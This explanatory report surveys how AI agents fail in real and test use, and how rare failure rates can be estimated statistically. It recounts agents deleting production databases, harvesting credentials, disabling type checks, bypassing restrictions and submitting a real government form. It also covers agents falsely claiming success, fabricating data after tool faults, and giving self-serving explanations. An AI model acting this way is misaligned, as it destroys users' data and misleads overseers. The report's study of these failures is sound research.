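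Other records support parts of the confession. The deletion request exists, and Crane confirms that the rules the agent cited match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. No other record supports the claim that the agent "guessed". The model may never have represented the difference between staging and production, and a differently worded question might have produced a different reason. This matters because an engineer who accepts the explanation might respond with a stronger rule against guessing and leave the token where it was.

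Agents can also be wrong about what they did. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), danniel-porto reports that Railway's own agent erased a database while investigating a crash, then suggested that he restore a backup. Railway's support replied that his screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. That reply was also automated, but it was based on a status in the platform's interface, which is better evidence than the agent's description.

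### When the usual way is blocked

In both deletions, the agent had met an obstacle. Grigorev's agent could not remove the remaining duplicates one by one, and Crane's had a credential that did not match. Each agent then improvised a fix far more destructive than the original problem, though only Grigorev's announced what it was going to do.

An unusual system state can make the expected action fail. The model then proposes another way to finish the task, using whatever tools and credentials it can reach. People tend to set permissions with the expected action in mind, so they may not have considered what the alternative could damage. The alternative may also depend on facts the agent did not need for its original plan, such as what a state file contains or what a token gives access to, and the agent had no particular reason to check them.

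Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, exploited a software flaw or evaded a limit in one of its tools. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead.

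Anthropic judged the effects on the outside world minimal. It is also changing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, which suggests it believes the tendency comes partly from training. The tendency would then be a latent defect in the model, triggered by a blocked task. The report covers only Anthropic's models and gives no rate for agents elsewhere. Tests may also contain more impossible tasks than ordinary work does.

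In one problem report that Al Hasan and Biswas studied, an agent met an authorization error while debugging, searched the developer's computer for credentials, and put the secrets it found into a request. Another agent could not resolve a mismatch between data types, so it turned off the code that checked them. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 155 instances of unauthorized modification in reports about bug fixing, and conclude that agents tend to change the environment instead of halting when they cannot solve a problem.

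The collection cannot show how strong that tendency is, because it lacks the cases in which agents halted properly. Users have little reason to report a safety failure when an agent stops and asks for help. Agents are also useful in large part because they persist. An agent that gave up whenever a command failed would finish very little, and most of the fixes that agents improvise are probably harmless.

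The deletion at Replit, an online coding platform company, is harder to fit into this pattern. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Al Hasan and Biswas mention that the agent had run unauthorized commands, but they do not describe an obstacle that came first. The case is better evidence that a code freeze, which is a rule for people, does not block an agent's commands unless someone also removes the agent's write access to the database.

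### What 547 reported failures can establish

Individual accidents show how a failure can happen, but not which kinds are typical. Al Hasan and Biswas studied a broader sample, starting with 16,586 reports from the public pages of 13 projects. The combined votes of three language models narrowed these to 789, and people read those and confirmed 547 failures.

Each failure received a severity grade from 1 to 5. A 4 (high) means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and a 5 (critical) means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. Of the 547 failures, 176 received a 4 and 150 received a 5, so about 60 percent were high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and security breaches in 101. More than 65 percent of incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

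The reports are skewed toward severe cases, since users are more likely to file one about a deleted project than about a small mistake they fixed in a minute. They also give no failure rate per task, so bug fixing may lead the list partly because people so often ask agents to fix bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that public reports probably underrepresent failures inside companies.

Their comparison of severity across kinds of task is more informative. Among the failures in bug fixing, 65.1 percent were high or critical, as were 68.4 percent of those in setup and configuration, but fewer than half of those in documentation and optimization. These shares don't depend on how often people assign each kind of task, although people may report different kinds of failure at different rates. The result also makes sense, because an agent configuring a server usually has permission to change more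 than an agent writing documentation does.

Failures that nobody notices go unreported, and some take a long time to surface. One developer asked an agent to set up a small database on Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and duplicated other services. The developer got no warning and discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill. The agent had never checked how much data there was or what the options cost. It had not run into an obstacle or improvised a fix.

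The study also offers only indirect evidence about unusual states. Its categories don't record whether a file was missing or a credential had changed before the agent went wrong. In the two closest categories, Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 136 incidents to false assumptions about the system and 105 to a failure to retrieve its current state. One incident can have several causes, so these numbers overlap.

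The causes are uncertain because public reports seldom include a full log of the agent's actions. Al Hasan and Biswas sometimes illustrate a cause with the agent's later admission, which has the same weakness as the PocketOS confession. They tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the surrounding software for only 15 incidents, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software. That sample is too small to show which kind of fault is more common.

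### Incidents with newer models

There is less public evidence about comparable accidents with newer models. The study's reports end in January 2026, and many omit the model involved. PocketOS's agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released several generations since. The October disclosures cover newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but those cases caused little damage, and Anthropic withheld many details at the request of the affected organizations.

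Other reports are too brief to establish much. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway user johanstivenrengifo writes that he asked the platform's agent to analyze a connection error and that it deleted his database and the disk that held his data. This looks very much like the PocketOS case, but the post doesn't identify the model or include a log. The dispute over the "Discarded" changes is a reason not to accept such a report without a log.

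A lack of detailed accounts is weak evidence that the accidents have stopped, because companies have little incentive to publish them and even a developer that is looking for problems can be slow to find them. Search Engine Journal reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and that Anthropic discovered it on September 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which models had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident.

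Tests do suggest some improvement. In prepared coding situations, the notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* report destructive behavior rates of 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6, compared with the 18 to 25 percent already mentioned for Claude Mythos Preview. On another measure in the same notes, the total failure rate fell from 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The size of the improvement evidently depends heavily on the test. If the accident rate has fallen by closer to half, doubling the number of similar tasks would produce about as many accidents as before.

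## What do agents do when a tool fails or falsely reports success?

An agent knows the system's state only through its tools. At DataTalks.Club, that state changed during a task, so the agent's information no longer matched it. A tool can cause the same mismatch by returning nothing, an old value, or "success" for a change that never happened.

### How the agent's picture goes wrong

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested four faults common when programs communicate over a network. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, so the agent sees a failure even though the change was made. A change can succeed but take time to appear, so a check one second later returns the old value. An operation with several parts can complete only some of them. Another program can change a record after the agent has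 read it.

A change in a tool's output format can be harder to notice. If a booking service switches from month-first to day-first dates, "03/04" still looks like a date, but it now means April 3 instead of March 4. The agent has an obvious clue only when reading a date the old way gives something impossible, such as a month numbered 25.

A tool can also return an outdated value that looks normal. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test in which five agents had to give India's current population, but a tool returned the 2011 census figure. Two agents noticed the year and gave the latest figure, while the other three presented the old one as current.

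A "success" reply can also be true but incomplete. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a database rule then adds a notification. Every program involved returns success, but the agent gets no information about the notification.

### A reservation that never moved

Suppose a hotel guest asks to arrive on Saturday instead of Friday, and an agent calls the update tool. The booking service puts the change in a queue and immediately replies "success", but the program that should write the change to the database crashes and loses it, so the reservation is still for Friday.

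The agent now has a tool result confirming a Saturday arrival. It moves the airport pickup to Saturday, cancels Friday's dinner table and emails the guest a confirmation. Each step would have been correct if the update had gone through. When the guest doesn't appear on Friday night, the hotel's software records a no-show, charges a fee and releases the room. The guest no longer has a reservation when they arrive on Saturday.

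Acting on the false belief also creates records that seem to confirm it. If the guest writes on Friday morning to double-check, a second agent may find the email and the pickup, both dated Saturday, and answer without opening the reservation. Even if it opens the reservation, which determines whether there is a room, it will find two other records that contradict it.

The first agent could have read the reservation again after the update, but that would have helped only if the tool read from the database rather than from a copy that already included the queued change. An old value wouldn't have proved that the update had failed, because the change might only have been delayed. Repeating an action is risky when it sends a payment or an email.

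Another approach is to record what each action assumes. *Mnemosyne* (2026) gives the example of a hotel booking that depends on a confirmed flight. The system checks this assumption against the latest observation, finds that the airline has cancelled the flight, and rejects the booking before it takes effect. This works only if someone has listed the right assumption and the latest observation is accurate.

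Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the actual database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly announce when they are done falsely claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures. A false tool reply can cause this, but so can misreading a correct result or skipping a step.

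### What agents do with wrong data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and made chosen tool calls return wrong results or none. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 2,100 runs with scheduled faults, the agents gave the correct answer 45.6 percent of the time and a wrong or unsupported one 17.3 percent of the time. In the rest, they either admitted that they couldn't get the data or gave no result.

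Runs ended with an invented or wrong answer far more often when a tool returned only part of the data without an error (38.3 percent) than when it refused access to a file (15.3 percent). One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees it and then builds an answer on it.

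To check that the content of the tool's reply caused the false answers, one experiment changed only that content and kept the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0 percent when it returned an explicit refusal. The gap was large for most models but small for Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents notice when a tool fails or returns a wrong result. The study ran Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in versions with and without extended reasoning, on 24 multi-step tasks. Another model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent of trials with a wrong value in the right format. They also did so in 26.8 percent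 of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

The wrong values did little damage to the simulated systems. After such a fault, 60.4 percent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3 percent of the time. Kraishan explains that when the agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report but not the system. In the reservation example, the false value is more dangerous because it determines what the agent changes next.

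### Permanent faults in tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server offers tools and carries out the agent's calls. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP servers and used GPT-4o to sort them by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted, so that they could inject faults in the proportions developers report.

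In the resulting fault model, 71.2 percent of faults are explicit errors, 19.1 percent are wrong or malformed results, and 9.7 percent are delays or missing replies. Permanent faults, which continue until someone repairs them, make up 91.3 percent. Intermittent faults, which come and go, make up 8.0 percent, and transient faults, which clear up by themselves, make up 0.75 percent. Transient faults probably make up a larger share in real use, because people seldom report an error that disappears when they try again.

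Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses. Faults reduced the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished fewer runs under faults (91.1 percent against 95.6 percent). They conclude that, for these two models, greater scale does not improve fault tolerance.

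The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The estimated difference in the share of the score retained was about −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37), so either model could have a considerable advantage. About half of the gap in completed runs existed without faults.

The design also gave the larger model few chances to do better. Once the injector chose a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to every tool. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent. If every tool returns an error for a whole run, no model can use them to do the task. The best response is to report the outage, but the scoring gave little credit for that. One agent explained that it couldn't reach a map tool, offered to try another approach and received zero on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling a tool and received 9.8 out of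 10 for fulfilling the task.

The case studies are better evidence of how agents handle permanent faults. In examples from the 120B model, agents treated these faults as temporary and retried with slightly different inputs. One agent noted that all three of its tools had refused access and that it could stop, then kept trying until it ran out of turns. Agents also kept calling tools for longer when the results contained wrong words instead of a permanent error message, receiving an average of 7.5 faulty results per run compared with 4.2. This fits the pattern of silent ingestion.

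### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing, so they need tools to read the screen, carry out each click and report the result. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source applications of this kind. In each failure, the agent's view of the task no longer matched the live screen.

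In one case, a desktop agent typed a WhatsApp greeting and clicked where it saw the send button. The agent's own small, transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. Nothing had checked which window would receive the click.

Shao and colleagues sort the failures into 11 patterns with three root causes:

| Root cause | Share | Defect patterns | Example |
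|---|---|---|---|
| State representation: the agent has a wrong or incomplete picture of the screen | 26.3% | Nonexistent results or targets; wrongly located targets; hidden parts of the screen state | A tool always gave the screen size as 1920 × 1080, whatever the actual display. |
| State transition: the software continues with a step that is invalid or achieves nothing | 55.5% | Unnoticed lack of progress; security checks treated as normal pages; too much text for the model; malformed calls; altered parameters; actions taken before the system is ready | The agent asked to scroll 200 pixels, and the tool scrolled 500. |
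| Synchronization: feedback no longer matches the screen or the available resources | 18.2% | Feedback given too early; lost or misread signals about sessions and windows | A browser tool marked an action as completed without looking at the page again. |

The failures produced incorrect behavior in 86.6 percent of cases, 119 of them without a crash or other signal that stopped the run. The shares of the three causes are less certain. The researchers first confirmed 99 defects from problem reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, so easily recognized mistakes may be overrepresented.

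They also built MalvaGuard, a static checker that examines an application's code without running it and looks for places where the code uses a tool or accepts its result without a necessary check. The researchers had identified 112 defects by hand in 20 other applications. MalvaGuard reported 150 defects in those applications, of which 86 were real, so its precision was 57.3 percent and its recall was 76.8 percent (86 of 112).

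For developers, finding 86 real defects before release is well worth reviewing 64 false alarms. But the recall figure counts only defects the researchers already knew about. The checker works best when the missing check belongs in the same part of the code as the tool call. It found every known case of malformed calls and altered parameters, but missed more defects when the check depended on code in several files.

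### The same error in a different place

If a service is temporarily unavailable, an agent should usually try again. If a required field is empty, it should correct the call, and if the service refuses access, it should stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the place where an error appears in the conversation affects which of these responses an agent chooses. The tests used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including several Llama and Qwen models.

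A model normally receives an error inside the tool's result. When errors arrived this way, five of the six models in the main part of the first study retried a call that had failed temporarily in at most 37 percent of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

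Llama-3.1-8B, however, kept calling tools after errors it could not fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note didn't make it stop in any of 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

Llama-3.3-70B had the same problem. It stopped correctly in 95 percent of cases with the original error, in 2 percent when the researchers removed the failed call, and in 100 percent when they kept the call and added a new message. For the models other than these two Llamas, removing the call and keeping it with the new message worked almost equally well on average.

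The researchers built the better form into the software that runs the model. They tested it on Kraishan's tasks and on ToolMaze, a benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu et al., 2026). On ToolMaze, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. There was no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. The software must recognize an error before moving it, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It can't help when a tool returns "success" for a lost update, because there is no error message to move.

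In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data and write a result file, but the data service refused access. Without the change, the agent wrote a file with invented contents in 33 percent of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50 percent with Qwen3-32B, though each percentage is based on only six tasks. With the change, it reported the refusal and wrote no file in all 12 runs. When the errors were temporary, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the change, up from three without it, while Qwen3-8B passed two, down from three.

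Instructions are similarly little use to an agent that doesn't know anything is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that agents asserted a missing value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Nearly all of the variation came from whether the tool's reply signaled the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate roughly tenfold. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, false answers after a refusal fell from 15 to 6 percent, but with partial data they went from 38 to 40 percent.

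### Will better models remove the problem?

Some evidence supports this view. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B gave more correct answers and fewer false ones than the 8B version. DeepSeek-V4 did much better than either, giving false answers in 5.5 percent of runs, but its rate was 27.2 percent in runs with partial data.

More capable agents can also repair some faults themselves. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success rate after a refusal rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. But Jha and colleagues counted changes to access rights as unsafe behavior, so a higher recovery score may come partly from actions that the owner of a real system would not want.

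Even strong models often repeat false information from a tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in web search results with plausible false ones. Across 14 models, agents repeated the false answer 68.0 percent of the time. Larger models generally repeated it less often, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still did so about half the time. On questions that these four models had answered correctly without searching, they repeated the false answer between 33.3 and 40.0 percent of the time.

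The 14 models were much better at rejecting absurd results. They repeated the false answer 12.6 percent of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Better general knowledge should reduce such errors further. But a model cannot learn from training which day a particular guest is due to arrive, so it depends on tools for that fact.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested a fault that a model cannot detect from the reply alone. Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many items are both red and large, and the service silently ignores "large". The agent receives the number of red items, which is a plausible answer. They found similar silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services.

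In tests, seven open models gave a wrong count in an average of 74.0 percent of faulty runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0 percent.

Extra queries can expose the fault. For example, the number of large red items plus the number of red items that aren't large should equal the total number of red items. If the service ignores "large" each time, the sum is twice that total. When the researchers told the three GPT-5.6 models to run this check themselves, wrong answers fell to between 2.5 and 6.9 percent. But correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, to between 15.3 and 29.2 percent, probably because the models mostly refused to answer.

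Results were better when the harness ran the check and withheld any count that failed it. The GPT-5.6 models then gave wrong answers in at most 1.4 percent of faulty runs and answered at least 95.8 percent of fault-free tasks correctly. When there was a fault, the user usually got no count, which is safer than a wrong count but leaves the task undone.

A warning from the harness was less dependable. Sol's wrong answers fell to 11.3 percent of faulty runs, but Terra still answered wrongly in 53.9 percent and Luna in 63.2 percent. A better model may therefore make better use of evidence that something is wrong, if the system is set up to provide it.

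In another test, warnings helped when the agent had other tools to try. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max on ToolMaze workflows with silent faults. They added notes to suspicious results, naming the problem and the tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that the notes raised success from 10.9 to 28.1 percent.

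The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning raised false answers from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. But Kraishan found that the reasoning versions of his models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often, but recovered no better. He counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so a model that recognized one only in its hidden reasoning would count as having missed it. This may explain part of the disagreement.

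The workflow agents follow can matter more than the model they use. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between cooperating agents in three model configurations. Changing the model rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of the failed runs, while switching to a workflow in which agents could often get the missing information another way rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent.

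None of these experiments used the newest models as agents. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade answers. Later models may well notice more inconsistencies, but in the reservation example the tool gives the same reply whether it stored or lost the update. Even an agent that read tool results perfectly would have to look at the reservation again to find out which had happened.

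## How low a failure rate can testing and statistics establish?

Testers usually estimate how often an agent fails by running it many times and counting the failures. When failures are as rare as in the earlier cloud example, where 2 tasks in a million end in harm, the count will almost always be zero. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is higher than people tend to expect.

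### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one run ends in failure, and suppose the runs are independent. The probability that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/N, N trials with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time, which is why 3/N is a 95 percent upper bound.

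10,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 150 times the rate of 2 in a million in the cloud example. Showing that the rate is below 2 in a million takes 1.5 million clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N for N runs, and the team needs about 2.4 million runs in total with no second failure.

Paying for more machines shortens the testing time. If each run takes five minutes, 1.5 million runs take 14 years on one machine but only about five days on a thousand. The statistical assumptions are harder to satisfy. The calculation is valid only if the test detects every failure, and many tool failures leave a wrong record without any error message. If the test detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/N.

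The test runs must also contain the same mix of system states as real use. In the cloud example, a representative set of 1.5 million runs would reach the dangerous state about 150 times. But engineers often rebuild a test environment from the same template before each run. If the dangerous state is a missing file and the template always includes it, none of the 1.5 million runs can fail in this way. The rule of three still gives an upper limit of 2 in a million, which is correct for the test environment but is no evidence about the failure rate at a company where people move files.

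A clean record is also weak evidence that the same number of future runs will be clean. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N clean runs, the probability that the next N will also be clean is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about one half. An engineer who starts out more optimistic will get a higher probability, but the extra confidence comes from the initial belief, not the test.

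### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

The IBM researcher Edward Adams published the classic evidence on rare software faults in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He used IBM's service records to estimate how long each known fault would take, on average, to cause a problem on one machine. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was roughly 5,000 years. A small minority of faults caused most of the problems customers noticed.

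A fault that makes each machine fail about once every 5,000 years would cause about one failure a year among 5,000 customers, but a tester who ran ten machines for a year would have only about 1 chance in 500 of seeing it. A product with a thousand such faults would fail about once every five years on each machine, and removing one of them would lower the failure rate by only a tenth of a percent. Finding and fixing the latest bug may therefore do very little for safety.

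Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in failure rate as engineers remove faults, do not avoid the need for excessive testing.

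Their conclusion depends on how demanding the target is. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be useful, and establishing a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 runs takes only 3,000 clean runs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

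Agents accumulate experience faster than aircraft software does. A service that handles a million tasks a day completes 1.5 million in a day and a half. Evidence that was too expensive to collect before release is therefore available soon afterward, but any failures during that time affect real customers.

Benchmarks are much too small to reveal rates this low. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent tries all right only 89 percent of the time.

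Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. The models had no tools, and 73 percent of their wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The test is good evidence that a single-try score can miss unreliability of several percent. It cannot detect a failure that happens once in a million tasks, because passing all 136 groups would show only that a model's failure rate is below about 2 percent per group.

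### Making the failure common on purpose

If the model rarely chooses the harmful action, a tester can alter the model so that it fails often, then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the real model produces the output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model does. The failure probability μ is then:

μ = E_q[1(event) · p(y)/q(y)]

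Here E_q means the average over outputs from the altered model, and 1(event) equals 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the output's weight. An output that the altered model produces a thousand times as often as the original model gets a weight of one thousandth, so the weighted average equals the original model's failure rate.

Suppose the true probability of failure is 10⁻⁶, and the altered model fails with probability 0.1. If the alteration makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor, each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. About 100 of 1,000 samples will be failures. Their weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, with a standard error a little under 10 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 110 million runs to be as precise.

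If the tester can read both models' probabilities, the weight is easy to calculate by taking the ratio of the two probabilities for each token in the output and multiplying these ratios together. In an agent's run, the tools' responses also affect what happens next, but their probabilities cancel out if the environment responds to a given tool call in the same way whichever model made it.

The method can go badly wrong if the alteration favors one way of failing and neglects another. Suppose an agent can delete a database either by calling a delete tool (true probability 10⁻⁷) or by writing a script (9 × 10⁻⁷). The altered model calls the tool in a tenth of runs but writes the script in only one run in 100 million. A batch of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no scripts, so the estimate will be about 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. All the observed weights will be equal, so nothing will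 look wrong. In roughly one batch in 100,000, a script will appear with a weight of 90, and the estimate will jump to about 9 percent. These rare overestimates bring the average over infinitely many batches up to exactly the true value.

Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They collect safe and unsafe examples, subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities or let the original take over after the first few tokens (words or parts of words). An automatic search chooses the settings. On harmful requests, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough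 to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

A more recent method reaches much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail more often, in the following steps:

1. The copy produces 128 outputs.
2. The software calculates a score that rises as the copy becomes more likely to fail, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model's probabilities.
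3. It changes the copy's parameters slightly to increase the result.
4. It strengthens the penalty if the importance weights have become too unequal, and relaxes it if they are more equal than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, training stops. The copy produces fresh outputs, and the software uses their weights to estimate the original model's failure probability.

The score in the second step can be approximate. If the failure is that an agent gains higher permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward delete commands. Some of the resulting outputs would not be real failures, which would waste samples without biasing the estimate. A score that missed some real failures would be worse, because it could leave out a whole way of failing, like the script in the example above.

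Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were simple, such as a particular word fragment appearing somewhere in the next 10 to 50 pieces of text, so the method's estimates could be checked. The model assigns the fragment a probability at every step, even when the fragment doesn't appear, and adding up these probabilities over about a million ordinary outputs gives an accurate reference value. The rarest event had a probability of about one in a billion.

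For single fragments with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to train the copy. With only 128 samples per estimate after training, 95 percent of repeated estimates for an event on GPT-2 fell within an error margin that averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude across events. That is a factor of about 15, so an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million could be estimated at anywhere from about 1 in 1.5 billion to 1 in 7 million. Such estimates can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred-million risk, but they are too imprecise for choosing between two guards whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

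The gains were much smaller when the event required three particular words. The greatest overall gain was 35-fold when the words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when any order was allowed. These events were also less rare than the hardest single-fragment ones, which explains some of the difference, because the method's advantage over plain sampling grows with rarity. For the most common three-word sequence, the method took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling, because training the copy took far longer than waiting for the event.

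A harmful action by an agent is probably more like the three-word events, because it often takes several tool calls and can happen in many ways. Agent runs are also far longer than 50 pieces of text. If the two models' probabilities differ by a random 2 percent or so at each of 10,000 steps, the weights will commonly vary by a factor of seven in either direction. Yang and colleagues found that performance held up between 10 and 50 steps, which is encouraging but far from a test on an agent.

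### Why earlier methods returned zero

Yang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for depending on the events they are meant to find. Angell and colleagues use examples of the bad behavior to build the altered model, and failures from that model to tune it. If the original model showed this behavior once in a billion runs, getting each example from it would take about a billion runs.

Another approach needs only a score for each output. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a score for reading difficulty to estimate how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their software cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and uses a rule that favors higher scores to decide whether to keep the new version. Repeating this many times shifts the stories toward text the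 model rarely writes. The software then combines runs that favor high scores to different degrees to recover the original probabilities.

Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their own events, allowing it 38 percent more computing time than one of their own estimates. It estimated 6.0 in 10,000 for an event with a probability of 6.2 in 10,000, and 0.7 in 100,000 for one with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. It found no cases of the three rarer events and returned zero for each, whereas Iterative Unalignment came within about 36 percent of the reference value each time. They did not tune the older method for each event, and its inventors designed it for continuous scores, so a specialist could perhaps have got better results from it. Still, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous error here, because it wrongly suggests that there is no risk.

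The choice of error measure can hide this problem. Under relative mean squared error, a standard measure, an estimate of zero has an error of 1, whatever the event's true probability. Plain sampling with 128 samples has an error of nearly 8 million for a one-in-a-billion event, because the few runs that find the event greatly overestimate its probability. Always estimating zero would therefore score nearly 8 million times better than plain sampling. Yang and colleagues found a similar case in practice, in which the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

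### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and divides the path to a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once a run has reached the previous one. If an event requires six successive stages, each with a 0.1 chance of being reached from the one before, its probability is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶.

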